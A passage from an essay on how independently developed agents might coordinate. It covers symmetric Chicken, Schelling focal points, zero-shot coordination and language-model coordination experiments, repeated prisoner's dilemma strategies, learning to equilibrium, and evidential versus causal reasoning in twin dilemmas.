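If a solution can depend only on the structure of the game, a symmetric game must have a symmetric solution. This matters most in Chicken, where one player holds and the other yields in each of the two equilibria without randomization. If both agents reason identically from the same information and nothing distinguishes their roles, then whenever one concludes that it should hold, the other will too. They therefore cannot reason their way to either of these equilibria.

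That leaves only the randomized equilibrium, in which each agent holds with probability 1/3 and expects 8/3, and they crash with probability 1/9. At any other shared probability of holding, both agents would have a reason to change. In an unequal equilibrium, one agent would get 4 and the other 2, an average of 3, so their inability to tell their roles apart lowers the average payoff by 1/3 per agent.

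Real agents nearly always differ in some way, such as which one arrived first or has the larger fleet. But they can use a difference to choose an equilibrium only if they interpret it the same way, and "whoever arrived first holds" and "whoever arrived first yields" work equally well. A population can settle on one of these conventions over time, but two strangers have had no time to do so.

Even the requirement that only the game's structure should matter is disputable. Suppose one agent has turned down a guaranteed 3 to play Chicken. The other could reason that a rational agent would do this only if it meant to hold and expected to get 4, and so yield. In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, how the agents came to play is irrelevant. Both should hold with probability 1/3, which gives the first agent an expected payoff of only 8/3, so turning down the 3 must have been a mistake. Van Damme discusses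 this conflict in a similar game and considers both positions coherent, but two agents who took different positions might well crash.

### Focal points and missing labels

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate using details that a game's payoffs leave out. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was Grand Central Terminal at noon. An option like this is called a focal point. People choose it because it stands out to them and they expect it to stand out to others.

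Schelling also asked pairs of people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched. Sixteen of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other said heads, so random pairs would have matched about 58 percent of the time instead of the 50 percent expected by chance. When he asked 40 people to claim part of $100 on terms like those of the division game, 36 claimed $50. Later experiments by Judith Mehta and colleagues showed that people look for focal points on purpose. Asked to name any year, many gave their birth year. When people were paid for matching a partner, most gave 1990, the year of the experiment.

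Most of these cues depend on a shared culture. English speakers say "heads or tails" in that order, and 1990 is a year in a human calendar. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives each player a salience function, which scores how strongly each equilibrium stands out to that player. If different equilibria stand out to the two players, there is no single focal point, however well they reason.

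Independently built agents are more likely to share cues that come from the structure of the options. If two agents look at a row of five identical boxes from opposite sides, they disagree about which box is first but agree about which is in the middle. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 have no middle number, since reversing their order swaps 50 with 51. People who choose 50 do so because it is a round number, but it would not be round for a species that counted in eights.

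The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller asked in 1990 how players can coordinate if they have no shared labels for their options. If they play repeatedly and see each other's choices, they can use the record of play instead. With two equally good options, each can choose at random until they match, which takes two rounds on average, and then keep choosing the same option. With three options, a mismatch in the first round leaves exactly one that neither has tried, and both can choose it in the second. Players who meet only once have no record to use. Even in repeated play some ambiguity remains, because two players who have matched on one of two options could also keep matching by both switching every round. Staying with the same option seems more natural to us, but players who choose it for that reason are relying on another focal point.

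### Programs trained separately

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained programs must cooperate the first time they meet. A program trained in self-play, with copies of itself, tends to develop conventions that an outsider cannot follow. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play, which randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game during training so that a program cannot rely on arbitrary labels.

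*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players get 1 if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Programs trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two trained separately would match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Programs trained by Other-Play choose the tenth lever because it is the only one they can both identify, and they get 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

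Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2021 that this is not always enough. A game can have several best solutions under Other-Play that are incompatible with each other, and separately trained programs may learn different ones. They added a rule for breaking such ties, but it helps only if every program uses it. This research therefore gives good evidence about separate training runs of a common method, but developers who had never been in contact would first have to choose the same method.

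### Focal points among language models

More recent evidence comes from language models whose developers had not agreed on any method of coordination. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 of them on questions that about 50 people had answered in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, each with a short list of options. One set of instructions told participants to pick an option, another to guess what a partner would pick, and a third to coordinate with a partner. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The main comparison used seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, and the researchers also tested GPT 5.4 and two Gemini models.

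They measured agreement with a coordination index, the probability that two participants drawn at random gave the same answer. If *n* participants answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). For example, if ten people choose among five options and split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the index is (30 + 2)/90, or about 0.36. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalized score of about 1.8, where 1 is what random choice would produce on average and 5 is perfect agreement. The average scores were:

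| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models agreed well when asked to coordinate, but much of that agreement was already there when they were just picking. Among people in Nottingham, agreement rose from 1.20 when they were just picking to 2.18 when they tried to coordinate. It rose only from 2.21 to 2.50 for the Llama models and from 1.99 to 2.14 for the Qwen models. This suggests that the models agree mainly because they have similar default choices, and that thinking about a partner adds little.

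These habits failed most clearly when the focal point was cultural. Asked to coordinate on one of five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose the first option listed. When the options were prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. The models scored slightly higher, 2.8, when they were not asked to coordinate.

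One question listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People mostly chose 2000 when guessing what a partner would pick, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. Primes are a standard example of something any advanced civilization would know, but any civilization could also see that 2000 is far from the other four numbers, which are consecutive. Two agents could therefore each rely on a universal cue and still choose different years.

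Aharon and colleagues then changed the instructions. Telling the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham in effect gave them the shared culture they had lacked. Their score on the times of the week rose to 4.74, with nearly all of them choosing Saturday night. This instruction did not help with the list of places, but telling the models to choose the option most unlike the others raised their score there to 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88. The models now agreed on Ontario, the only place outside the United States, while people agreed on Florida. Models and people could therefore fail to coordinate with each other even though each group coordinates about equally well among themselves.

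Raising the reasoning setting of the two GPT-oss models from low to medium or high did not clearly improve their results either, and sometimes made them worse. The larger model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. When told to think about Nottingham, it sometimes chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league, over 2000. Other models may do better, but more reasoning can also produce more candidates for a focal point, and an agent still has to guess which of them its partner will find.

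The models did well in a game where the board itself provided the cue. Two players each decide which of them should get each disk on the board. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Any division they fully agree on is an equilibrium. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human choices, behaved much like a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player. With a model on one side, the two players earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 when people played both sides. Strangers could plausibly share nearness as a cue, provided they see the same board.

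Using models from a single family raised agreement substantially, though the paper is inconsistent about how much. According to its text, people still did better on the Nottingham questions when guessing or coordinating, but in its table the Llama models score higher on both. Mixing people with GPT-oss-120B lowered agreement, even though that model had learned from human writing. The mixed group's score for coordinating was 0.54 lower than that of people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones. Agreement was therefore highest among agents with the most similar origins. Agents with no common source would have even less reason to share a focal point, except where the structure of the game offers only one.

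## Ask what repetition, learning and selection would have taught the agents

Agents that meet once, with no past, have to guess which equilibrium the other expects. Most real agents have a past, so they may have learned from earlier encounters or descend from agents that did well in them. Expecting to meet again also changes what is rational for two agents, even before either has learned anything.

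### Why repetition can sustain cooperation

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with no known last round, so backward induction has no starting point. Each agent values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. A δ below 1 can reflect impatience, a chance that the relationship will end, or both.

One possible strategy, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other agent defects and then defect forever. Two agents that follow it get 3 in every round. An agent that departs from it gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, which is worth a weighted average of

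5(1 − δ) + 1 × δ = 5 − 4δ.

This exceeds 3 only if δ is below 1/2, so a threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation when both agents' weights are at least 1/2. The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to an opponent that will always defect. But an agent with a weight of 0.4 expects 3.4 from defecting, so it defects at once. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are.

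Many other outcomes are equilibria too. If the agents are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, provided each agent gets more than its floor, the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is 1. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it in the 1950s, before anyone published a proof. The proof generalizes grim trigger. The agents follow a sequence of moves with the desired averages, and if one departs from it, the other holds it to its floor from then on. Departing is unprofitable when δ is large enough, because the permanent loss then outweighs the one-round gain.

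For example, the senior of two agents could defect in every third round while the junior always cooperates. The senior then averages about 3.67 per round and the junior 2. The junior accepts this because rebelling would leave it with 1, and the arrangement is an equilibrium if both weights are at least 3/4. Now suppose two agents from societies with this custom meet, and each considers itself the senior. They cooperate for two rounds and both defect in the third. Each treats the other's defection as a breach and punishes it permanently, so they end up with 1 per round even though they have the same rule and the same patience.

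Patience is therefore a reason to expect that cooperation is possible between strangers. It gives no reason to expect any particular form of it.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments between computer programs to find good strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes both and reruns the second. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, with the payoffs used here. The highest average score won. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both.

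Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to five properties. It is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation afterwards, it does not try to outdo its opponent, and it is simple. It cannot outscore an opponent in any single match, since it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won because many of its matches were long runs of mutual cooperation.

Under the announced rules of Axelrod's second tournament, a match had a 0.00346 chance of ending after any given move. This put the weight on the next round above 0.996, far more than cooperation requires. Knight and his coauthors restored the surviving Fortran code of the entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the runs, with an average score of 2.878. A program by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit for tat but can break out of a cycle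 of alternating retaliation, won 31 percent, with an average score of 2.861. Axelrod's single run could therefore easily have had a different winner. Knight and his coauthors also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit for tat, and that several lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents or when moves sometimes went wrong.

Axelrod's entrants were also far from independent of each other. They were all people, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts that the main results of the first tournament were already public when he invited entries for the second. It also reports simulations in which successful strategies multiplied. These almost always ended with a cooperating population in which tit for tat was the most common strategy. This is decent evidence that selection can favour cooperation among strategies that people think of, but entries from several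 unconnected civilizations might look very different.

### Strategies that displace tit for tat

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a few newcomers using any other strategy. If *u*(*s*, *t*) is the payoff to *s* against *t*, this means that for every other strategy *t*, either *u*(*s*, *s*) > *u*(*t*, *s*), or *u*(*s*, *s*) = *u*(*t*, *s*) and *u*(*s*, *t*) > *u*(*t*, *t*). If exactly one strategy met this condition in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, selection might lead separate populations to it.

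Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable when the future matters enough, because some mixture of rare newcomers can outperform it. For example, a population of tit-for-tat players might be joined by a few who play tit for two tats, defecting only after two defections in a row. The two types always cooperate with each other, so they score the same and selection favors neither. Suppose a few suspicious players then arrive, who defect first and play tit for tat afterwards. A tit-for-tat player and a suspicious player take turns defecting, and each gets 25 points in ten rounds. A player of tit for two tats overlooks the first defection and gets 0 once and 3 nine times, for a total of 27. It therefore outperforms tit for tat as long as suspicious players keep turning up.

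Boyd showed two years later that the result changes if players sometimes make mistakes, because mistakes reveal differences between strategies that would otherwise stay hidden. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 each until another mistake. In simulations published in 1993, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that win-stay, lose-shift did better under such errors. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. If one of two players using this strategy defects by accident, the victim switches to defection while the other defects again. Both now get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. A win-stay, lose-shift player that accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator also keeps defecting, whereas tit for tat goes back to cooperating.

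In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that exploit opponents who adapt. One of these, an extortion strategy, remembers only the last round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner's long-run average exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it an average of 21/11 (about 1.91) and the extortioner 41/11 (about 3.73). An opponent that just adjusts its play to raise its own score will end up always cooperating. But two extortioners playing each other soon reach mutual defection and stay there, so extortion does badly once it becomes common.

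Selection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore produce retaliators, forgivers, opportunists and, at least for a time, extortioners. Which of these a population contains depends on how often its members make mistakes and which opponents they have met.

### Mistakes and the long run

Mistakes can also move a population from one equilibrium to another. In 1993, Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob used this to predict which equilibrium a population will play most of the time. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it over the long run stays above zero as the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

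In a population of 100 stag hunters, each hunter makes the best reply to the previous round, except for an occasional mistake. Stag is the best reply if more than 75 of them hunted stag. When all of them hunt stag, it takes 26 mistakes in the same round to make everyone switch to hare, but when all of them hunt hare, it takes 76 to make everyone switch to stag. If each hunter makes a mistake with a small probability ε, the chances of these switches are roughly proportional to ε²⁶ and ε⁷⁶. As ε shrinks, the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare, which is the risk-dominant choice. The hunters need no theory of equilibrium selection or knowledge of each other's reasoning for this to happen.

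That makes the argument more attractive than Harsanyi and Selten's for separate populations. Two planets on which hunters played the same stag hunt, with the same kind of mistakes, would both end up hunting hare, but this could take a very long time. If each hunter makes a mistake one time in ten, 26 hunters make mistakes in the same round only about once in 240,000 rounds, so a population that began by hunting stag could easily still be doing so when the two populations meet. Smaller groups switch to hare much sooner.

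The result also depends on what causes mistakes. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if the rate of mistakes can vary with the state of the population, the population can settle on either equilibrium, depending on those rates. For instance, hunters who experiment less when they are well fed would rarely leave the better equilibrium. Anyone who predicts that two populations will settle on the same equilibrium therefore has to assume that their members make mistakes in similar ways and face similar games.

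### Populations that never met

Players from a population that has converged on one strategy can still cooperate poorly with players from a population that has converged on another. Suppose tit for tat takes over on one planet and win-stay, lose-shift on another. When players from the two planets meet, they cooperate until one makes a mistake. Say the tit-for-tat player defects by accident. In the next round it copies its partner's cooperation, but the partner switches to defection because it just got 0. The tit-for-tat player then retaliates, and the partner defects again because it just got 5. After this mutual defection, the tit-for-tat player defects once more and its partner switches to cooperation, which repeats the moves from the round of the accident. The cycle takes three rounds, and each player averages (5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2.

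The average payoffs to each player after a single mistake are:

| After one mistake | Other plays tit for tat | Other plays win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.5 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 3 |

Both strategies are "cooperative", and two observers who studied one planet each would both report that the inhabitants cooperate, punish defection and recover from it. Yet the mixed pair does worse than either matching pair, so choosing a rule for repeated play is itself a coordination game, like choosing which side of the road to drive on.

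So even if cooperation appears wherever intelligence does, as *Alien Axiology* expects, strategies that evolved separately might not work with each other. Similar strategies might well do so, and a forgiving strategy should cope with more partners than a strict one. But this would have to be shown for the particular strategies, including what they do after an accident.

### Learning to predict a stranger

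Two such players would do better if they noticed the cycle and changed their ways. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, under certain conditions, rational agents learn enough about each other to reach approximate equilibrium play. Their agents play the same game indefinitely and see all of each other's moves. Each knows its own payoffs, has a prior over the strategies the other might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff. The agents need not share a prior or know each other's payoffs. But each prior must contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to how the other really behaves. (A slightly weaker condition is enough: an agent must not give probability zero to anything that can actually happen.)

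The probability an agent initially gives to its opponent's true strategy can be small. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/1000 to its opponent playing tit for tat and 999/1000 to its opponent tossing a coin in each round. Each move that matches tit for tat doubles the odds in favour of that hypothesis, so after ten such moves the odds have grown by a factor of 1,024 and tit for tat is the more likely hypothesis. As an agent's forecasts of its opponent's play become accurate, a best reply to the forecast becomes nearly a best reply to the opponent's real behaviour. When this is true of both agents, their play comes close to that of some Nash equilibrium.

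The theorem doesn't determine which one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two such agents either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever. If each agent expects the other to cooperate up to some unknown round and defect from then on, it keeps cooperating until it thinks the other's defection is near enough, and then defects first. If both began with optimistic priors, they may cooperate forever.

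Agents can also stay wrong about things they never test. Two agents might each believe that the other almost certainly always defects, with only a 1% chance that it would answer cooperation with cooperation. If neither thinks that chance is worth losing a point to test, both defect in every round and never see evidence against their beliefs, even if both would have answered cooperation with cooperation. They still predict what will happen perfectly. Kalai and Lehrer's result is about predicting this observed course of play, and it puts no limit on how long the agents may take to learn to do so.

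### How hard a grain of truth is to supply

Giving every possibility some probability is hard because each agent's best plan depends on its beliefs about the other. Adding strategies to the prior therefore changes what the agents do, and the prior must then include the new behaviour as well.

Suppose two agents play matching pennies repeatedly, and each considers a long list of deterministic programs that includes the one the other is running. Each would learn to predict the other's next move. Both would then win every round, which is impossible because one player's win is the other's loss. At least one of them must therefore be running a program that is not on the other's list. John Nachbar proved a general version of this in 1997. If agents can learn to predict a wide enough range of strategies, and the range is similar for both, then their best replies fall outside it.

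Allowing agents to randomize doesn't easily solve the problem of learning to predict each other. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that in a game like matching pennies, perfectly rational agents who are slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs can fail to learn to predict each other or to approach equilibrium. In equilibrium, each agent must choose heads or tails with probabilities that make the other indifferent between them. Those probabilities depend on the other's payoffs, which the agent doesn't know exactly. If the probabilities are slightly off, the other agent strictly prefers one side of the coin and stops randomizing. Strangers would face the same uncertainty about each other's payoffs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the impossibility results as identifying properties that no class of strategies can have all at once if it allows a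 grain of truth, meaning that each agent gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, claim a general solution. They construct a class that contains every computable strategy and also the best replies to reasonable priors over the class. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Each agent's beliefs depend on the others' beliefs, and the oracle resolves this circularity by selecting one consistent set of answers, which all the agents share. Bayesian agents with beliefs over this class then converge to approximate equilibrium in a known repeated game. If they don't know the game, the proof assumes they all use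 Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

This is an advance on the mathematical problem, since earlier work had found a grain of truth only in small classes of strategies. It helps less with strangers, because several consistent sets of oracle answers may exist, just as a game may have several equilibria, and two civilizations would have to use the same set. Computable procedures can approximate the oracle to any desired accuracy, but an agent running one cannot in general tell how close its approximation is.

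### Reasoning agents in repeated games

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks whether language models could reach equilibrium in repeated games without special training. Such models choose partly at random, so Kang relaxes a different condition, that agents always make a best reply. If each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, has a grain of truth, and eventually comes close to a best reply to its own beliefs, then their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

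Kang avoids Nachbar's result in two ways. Kang's theorem requires agents to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, an idea from Thomas Norman's 2022 work. It also excludes games in which every player, by committing to a fixed action and letting the others reply, would get less than the lowest payoff the others could otherwise hold it to. Matching pennies is one such game, because always showing heads loses 1 per round, while tossing a fair coin loses nothing on average. The four games used here are not in this class.

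Under the main theorem, agents can have different learning rules, priors and ways of reasoning, as long as each satisfies the theorem's conditions. This makes it one of the more useful results for independently built agents. Kang's version for language models is narrower. Each agent picks one hypothesis about the other's strategy at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays the best reply to it. The hypotheses come from a finite set that must include the other's true strategy, and observation must eventually rule out the alternatives that would call for a different reply. The theorem assumes that the set includes the true strategy, which is the hard condition to meet when the agents are strangers.

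Kang's experiments do not test that assumption on strangers either, because every run paired two copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, for at least 200 rounds. The copies played five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with 20 runs for each game and method. Some copies picked a hypothesis about their opponent and planned ahead against it, while others just predicted the next move and replied to it. With both methods, the copies played some equilibrium-consistent pair of actions in all of rounds 190 to 200. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as successes on this measure.

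Kang then named one cooperative equilibrium in the prompt and told each copy to expect the other to follow it. The planning method kept to that equilibrium at least 99.5 percent of the time in every game, and the simpler methods never did. When the copies had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, the planning method's score fell to between 73 and 79 percent. The comparison is good evidence that looking beyond the next round helps agents carry out a cooperative plan. But the plan was given in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how models from different developers would manage without that help.

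### Learning rules and the equilibria they select

Many learning rules are simpler than Bayesian updating, such as shifting toward actions that have worked well. Game theorists call a rule uncoupled if an agent adjusts based on its own payoffs and observed play, but not on the others' payoffs. This is a natural restriction for strangers. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that if agents adjust smoothly and without randomness, no uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. This holds even among games with only one equilibrium, so the difficulty of choosing between several equilibria doesn't explain the result.

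Hart and Mas-Colell had proved a weaker result for uncoupled agents three years earlier. If each agent switches to other actions in proportion to how much it regrets not having played them, the overall record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, the arrangements that a shared signal such as a traffic light could support. That set is usually large, and different records of play can approach different parts of it.

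Agents that experiment at random can get around the 2003 result, if it is enough that they play close to equilibrium most of the time. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse one such procedure and find which equilibria it selects:

1. Each agent holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a slightly randomized best reply to it for a fixed period.
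2. At the end of the period, it may test the belief against what it has observed. If the test rejects the belief, the agent draws a new one at random.
3. If the belief passes, the agent may still explore by drawing a new one. The probability of this is ξ raised to the power *f*(*V*), where ξ is a small number, *V* is the payoff the agent expects and *f* is an increasing function. Agents that are doing well therefore explore less.

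As ξ approaches zero, the agents spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest *f*(*V*) among the agents. The agent with the lowest value is the most likely to explore and upset the equilibrium, so the equilibria that last are those in which even this agent has little reason to explore.

In the stag hunt, this procedure selects the opposite outcome to uniform mistakes. Suppose *f*(*V*) is the average payoff per round and ξ is 0.1. A hunter who gets 4 from stag explores with probability 0.0001, and one who gets 3 from hare explores with probability 0.001. Mutual stag hunting is therefore more durable, and its advantage grows as ξ shrinks. Two populations could learn from the same game indefinitely and still settle on different equilibria, because one experimented at a constant rate and the other experimented less when it was doing well.

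Wang and Wu apply their result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough past rounds and observe output accurately, every stochastically stable outcome is collusive under suitable learning settings. The lowest profit among the firms is then higher than the lowest in the ordinary competitive equilibrium, and identical firms can come close to sharing a monopoly's profit. Competing in every round is still an equilibrium, as the folk theorem suggests, but firms that learn this way do not stay in it.

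The theorem assumes that all the agents use this procedure. They can differ in how often they test their beliefs, how they draw new ones and which function *f* they use, but they must keep their strategies fixed over the same periods and know how the game works. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their current version needs this coordination. They also cite other learning rules, some of which select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, while others lead to outcomes that have a high total payoff but are not equilibria.

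Even the differences that the theorem permits can determine who benefits. In Chicken, if both agents use the same *f*, the smallest payoff is 2 in either unequal equilibrium and 8/3 in the randomized one, so the procedure selects the randomized one, in which the agents sometimes crash. Suppose the second agent's designer divides its payoffs by four before applying *f*. This agent then has the lower value in every equilibrium and is the more restless of the two, so the procedure selects the equilibrium that is best for it, in which it holds and gets 4 on the original scale while the first agent yields and gets 2. Utility has no natural unit, so neither scale is wrong. Two designers who had never been in contact would have no reason to choose matching scales, and the procedure would favor the agent with the smaller numbers.

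## Ask whether an agent's own choice is evidence about the other's

The dominance argument for defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma works only if an agent can hold the other's choice fixed while it compares its own options. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is an exact copy of the agent, running the same program on the same inputs, so both will make the same choice. They will get 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect, and the agent would rather have 3. But neither can influence the other, so defection still dominates.

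Two theories of rational choice disagree about whether an agent should count its own choice as evidence about the other's. In causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an act by what it causes. In evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what the act indicates about things it doesn't cause, such as what a similar agent is doing elsewhere. Agents following either theory maximize their expected utility given their beliefs, so both fit the definition of a rational agent used so far. The two theories recommend the same act whenever the other's choice is unrelated to the agent's own.

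### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent sees $1,000 in a transparent box next to a closed one, and can take both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Agents that take only the closed box usually get $1 million, while agents that take both usually get $1,000. But the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so whatever the closed box holds, taking both yields $1,000 more.

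Steven Brams's *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975) presents the prisoner's dilemma as a symmetrical version of this puzzle. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that the two are the same problem. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines the $1,000.

Lewis reached this version by removing what he considered inessential from Newcomb's problem. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided the million depends on a process whose outcome could be used to predict the choice. One such process is putting a replica of the agent in the same situation and seeing what it does. A fellow prisoner is also a replica, though usually a poor one.

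Even a poor replica can make the two theories disagree. Lewis calculated that they disagree once the probability of a match, averaged over the agent's two possible choices, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, that threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Lewis would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were, since his choice wouldn't affect whether he got the million. His argument shows only that a person who would leave the thousand because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar prisoner.

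### The threshold of 5/7

The payoffs used here demand more similarity than Lewis's. Suppose the other agent matches the agent's choice with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and defecting has an expected payoff of *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better under evidential decision theory when

3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* > 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

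A causal decision theorist instead starts from a fixed probability *q* that the other cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting 1 + 4*q*, so defecting is always better, by 1 + *q*. Making the agents more alike doesn't change this comparison, even if they are certain to make the same choice.

The two agents must be likely to make the same choice both when the first one cooperates and when it defects. If 95 percent of agents defect for reasons unrelated to their partner's choice, a defector matches its partner 95 percent of the time, but a cooperator does so only 5 percent of the time. Let *c* be the probability of a match if the agent cooperates and *d* the probability if it defects. The agent should then cooperate if 3*c* + 4*d* > 5. When an agent's choice is no evidence about the other's, *c* + *d* = 1 and the left side is at most 4. A record of the two agents' choices therefore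 has to show that the other's choice varies with the agent's own, not just that they usually act alike.

The threshold also varies with the payoffs, and would be 3/4 with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Two evidential reasoners could agree that their choices will match with probability 0.73 and still choose differently because their payoffs differ. If they foresaw this, they would have to lower their estimate of how often they match.

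### Superrationality and the fallacy of the twins

In *Scientific American* in 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended the argument from copies to rational players in general. He reasoned that if the dilemma has a rational answer, every rational player will find it, so they will all choose alike. Since mutual cooperation leaves each player better off than mutual defection, he concluded that the answer must be to cooperate. He called players who reason this way superrational.

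Hofstadter tried the game on twenty acquaintances. Each made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others, and the payoffs were the ones used here, in dollars. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If all had cooperated, each would have earned $57. The group split even though its members had far more in common than two strangers from separate worlds would.

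The economist Ken Binmore calls the argument the fallacy of the twins. He accepts that identical rational players will choose alike, but denies that a player can use this fact to decide what the choice will be. If the twins can't choose differently, they face a choice between payoffs of 3 and 1. Cooperating is then obviously right, but the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If each is free to choose either act, each must compare cooperating and defecting while holding the other's choice fixed, and defecting gives the higher payoff. Both twins see this, so both defect. They still choose alike, but this doesn't give either twin control over the other's choice.

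One reply comes from Leslie (1991), who imagines having a double in another half of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does. If he wants a bird there killed, he need only throw a stone appropriately here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says it is not true causation but is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. An evidential reasoner could also reply without claiming any control. An agent that is sure it will get 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects has no reason to care about a payoff of 5 that it knows it will never receive.

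Imperfect likeness also answers half of Binmore's objection. If two agents make the same choice with probability 0.9, all four outcomes are possible, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating has the higher expected payoff (2.7 against 1.4) if an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. It doesn't answer the other half, that being alike doesn't give one agent control over the other's choice. I don't think any calculation can settle that, because the two sides disagree about which calculation an agent should act on.

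A medical example makes many philosophers wary of evidential reasoning. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for a harmless fruit and a fatal illness. Eating the fruit is evidence of having the gene, but avoiding it would not remove the gene, so abstaining seems pointless. Evidential theorists often reply that the agent can already feel its taste for the fruit, so eating it gives no further evidence of the gene. The same reply may remove the evidential reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that already knows its own payoffs and way of reasoning may learn little more about similar agents from its final choice.

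### Where strangers' similarity would come from

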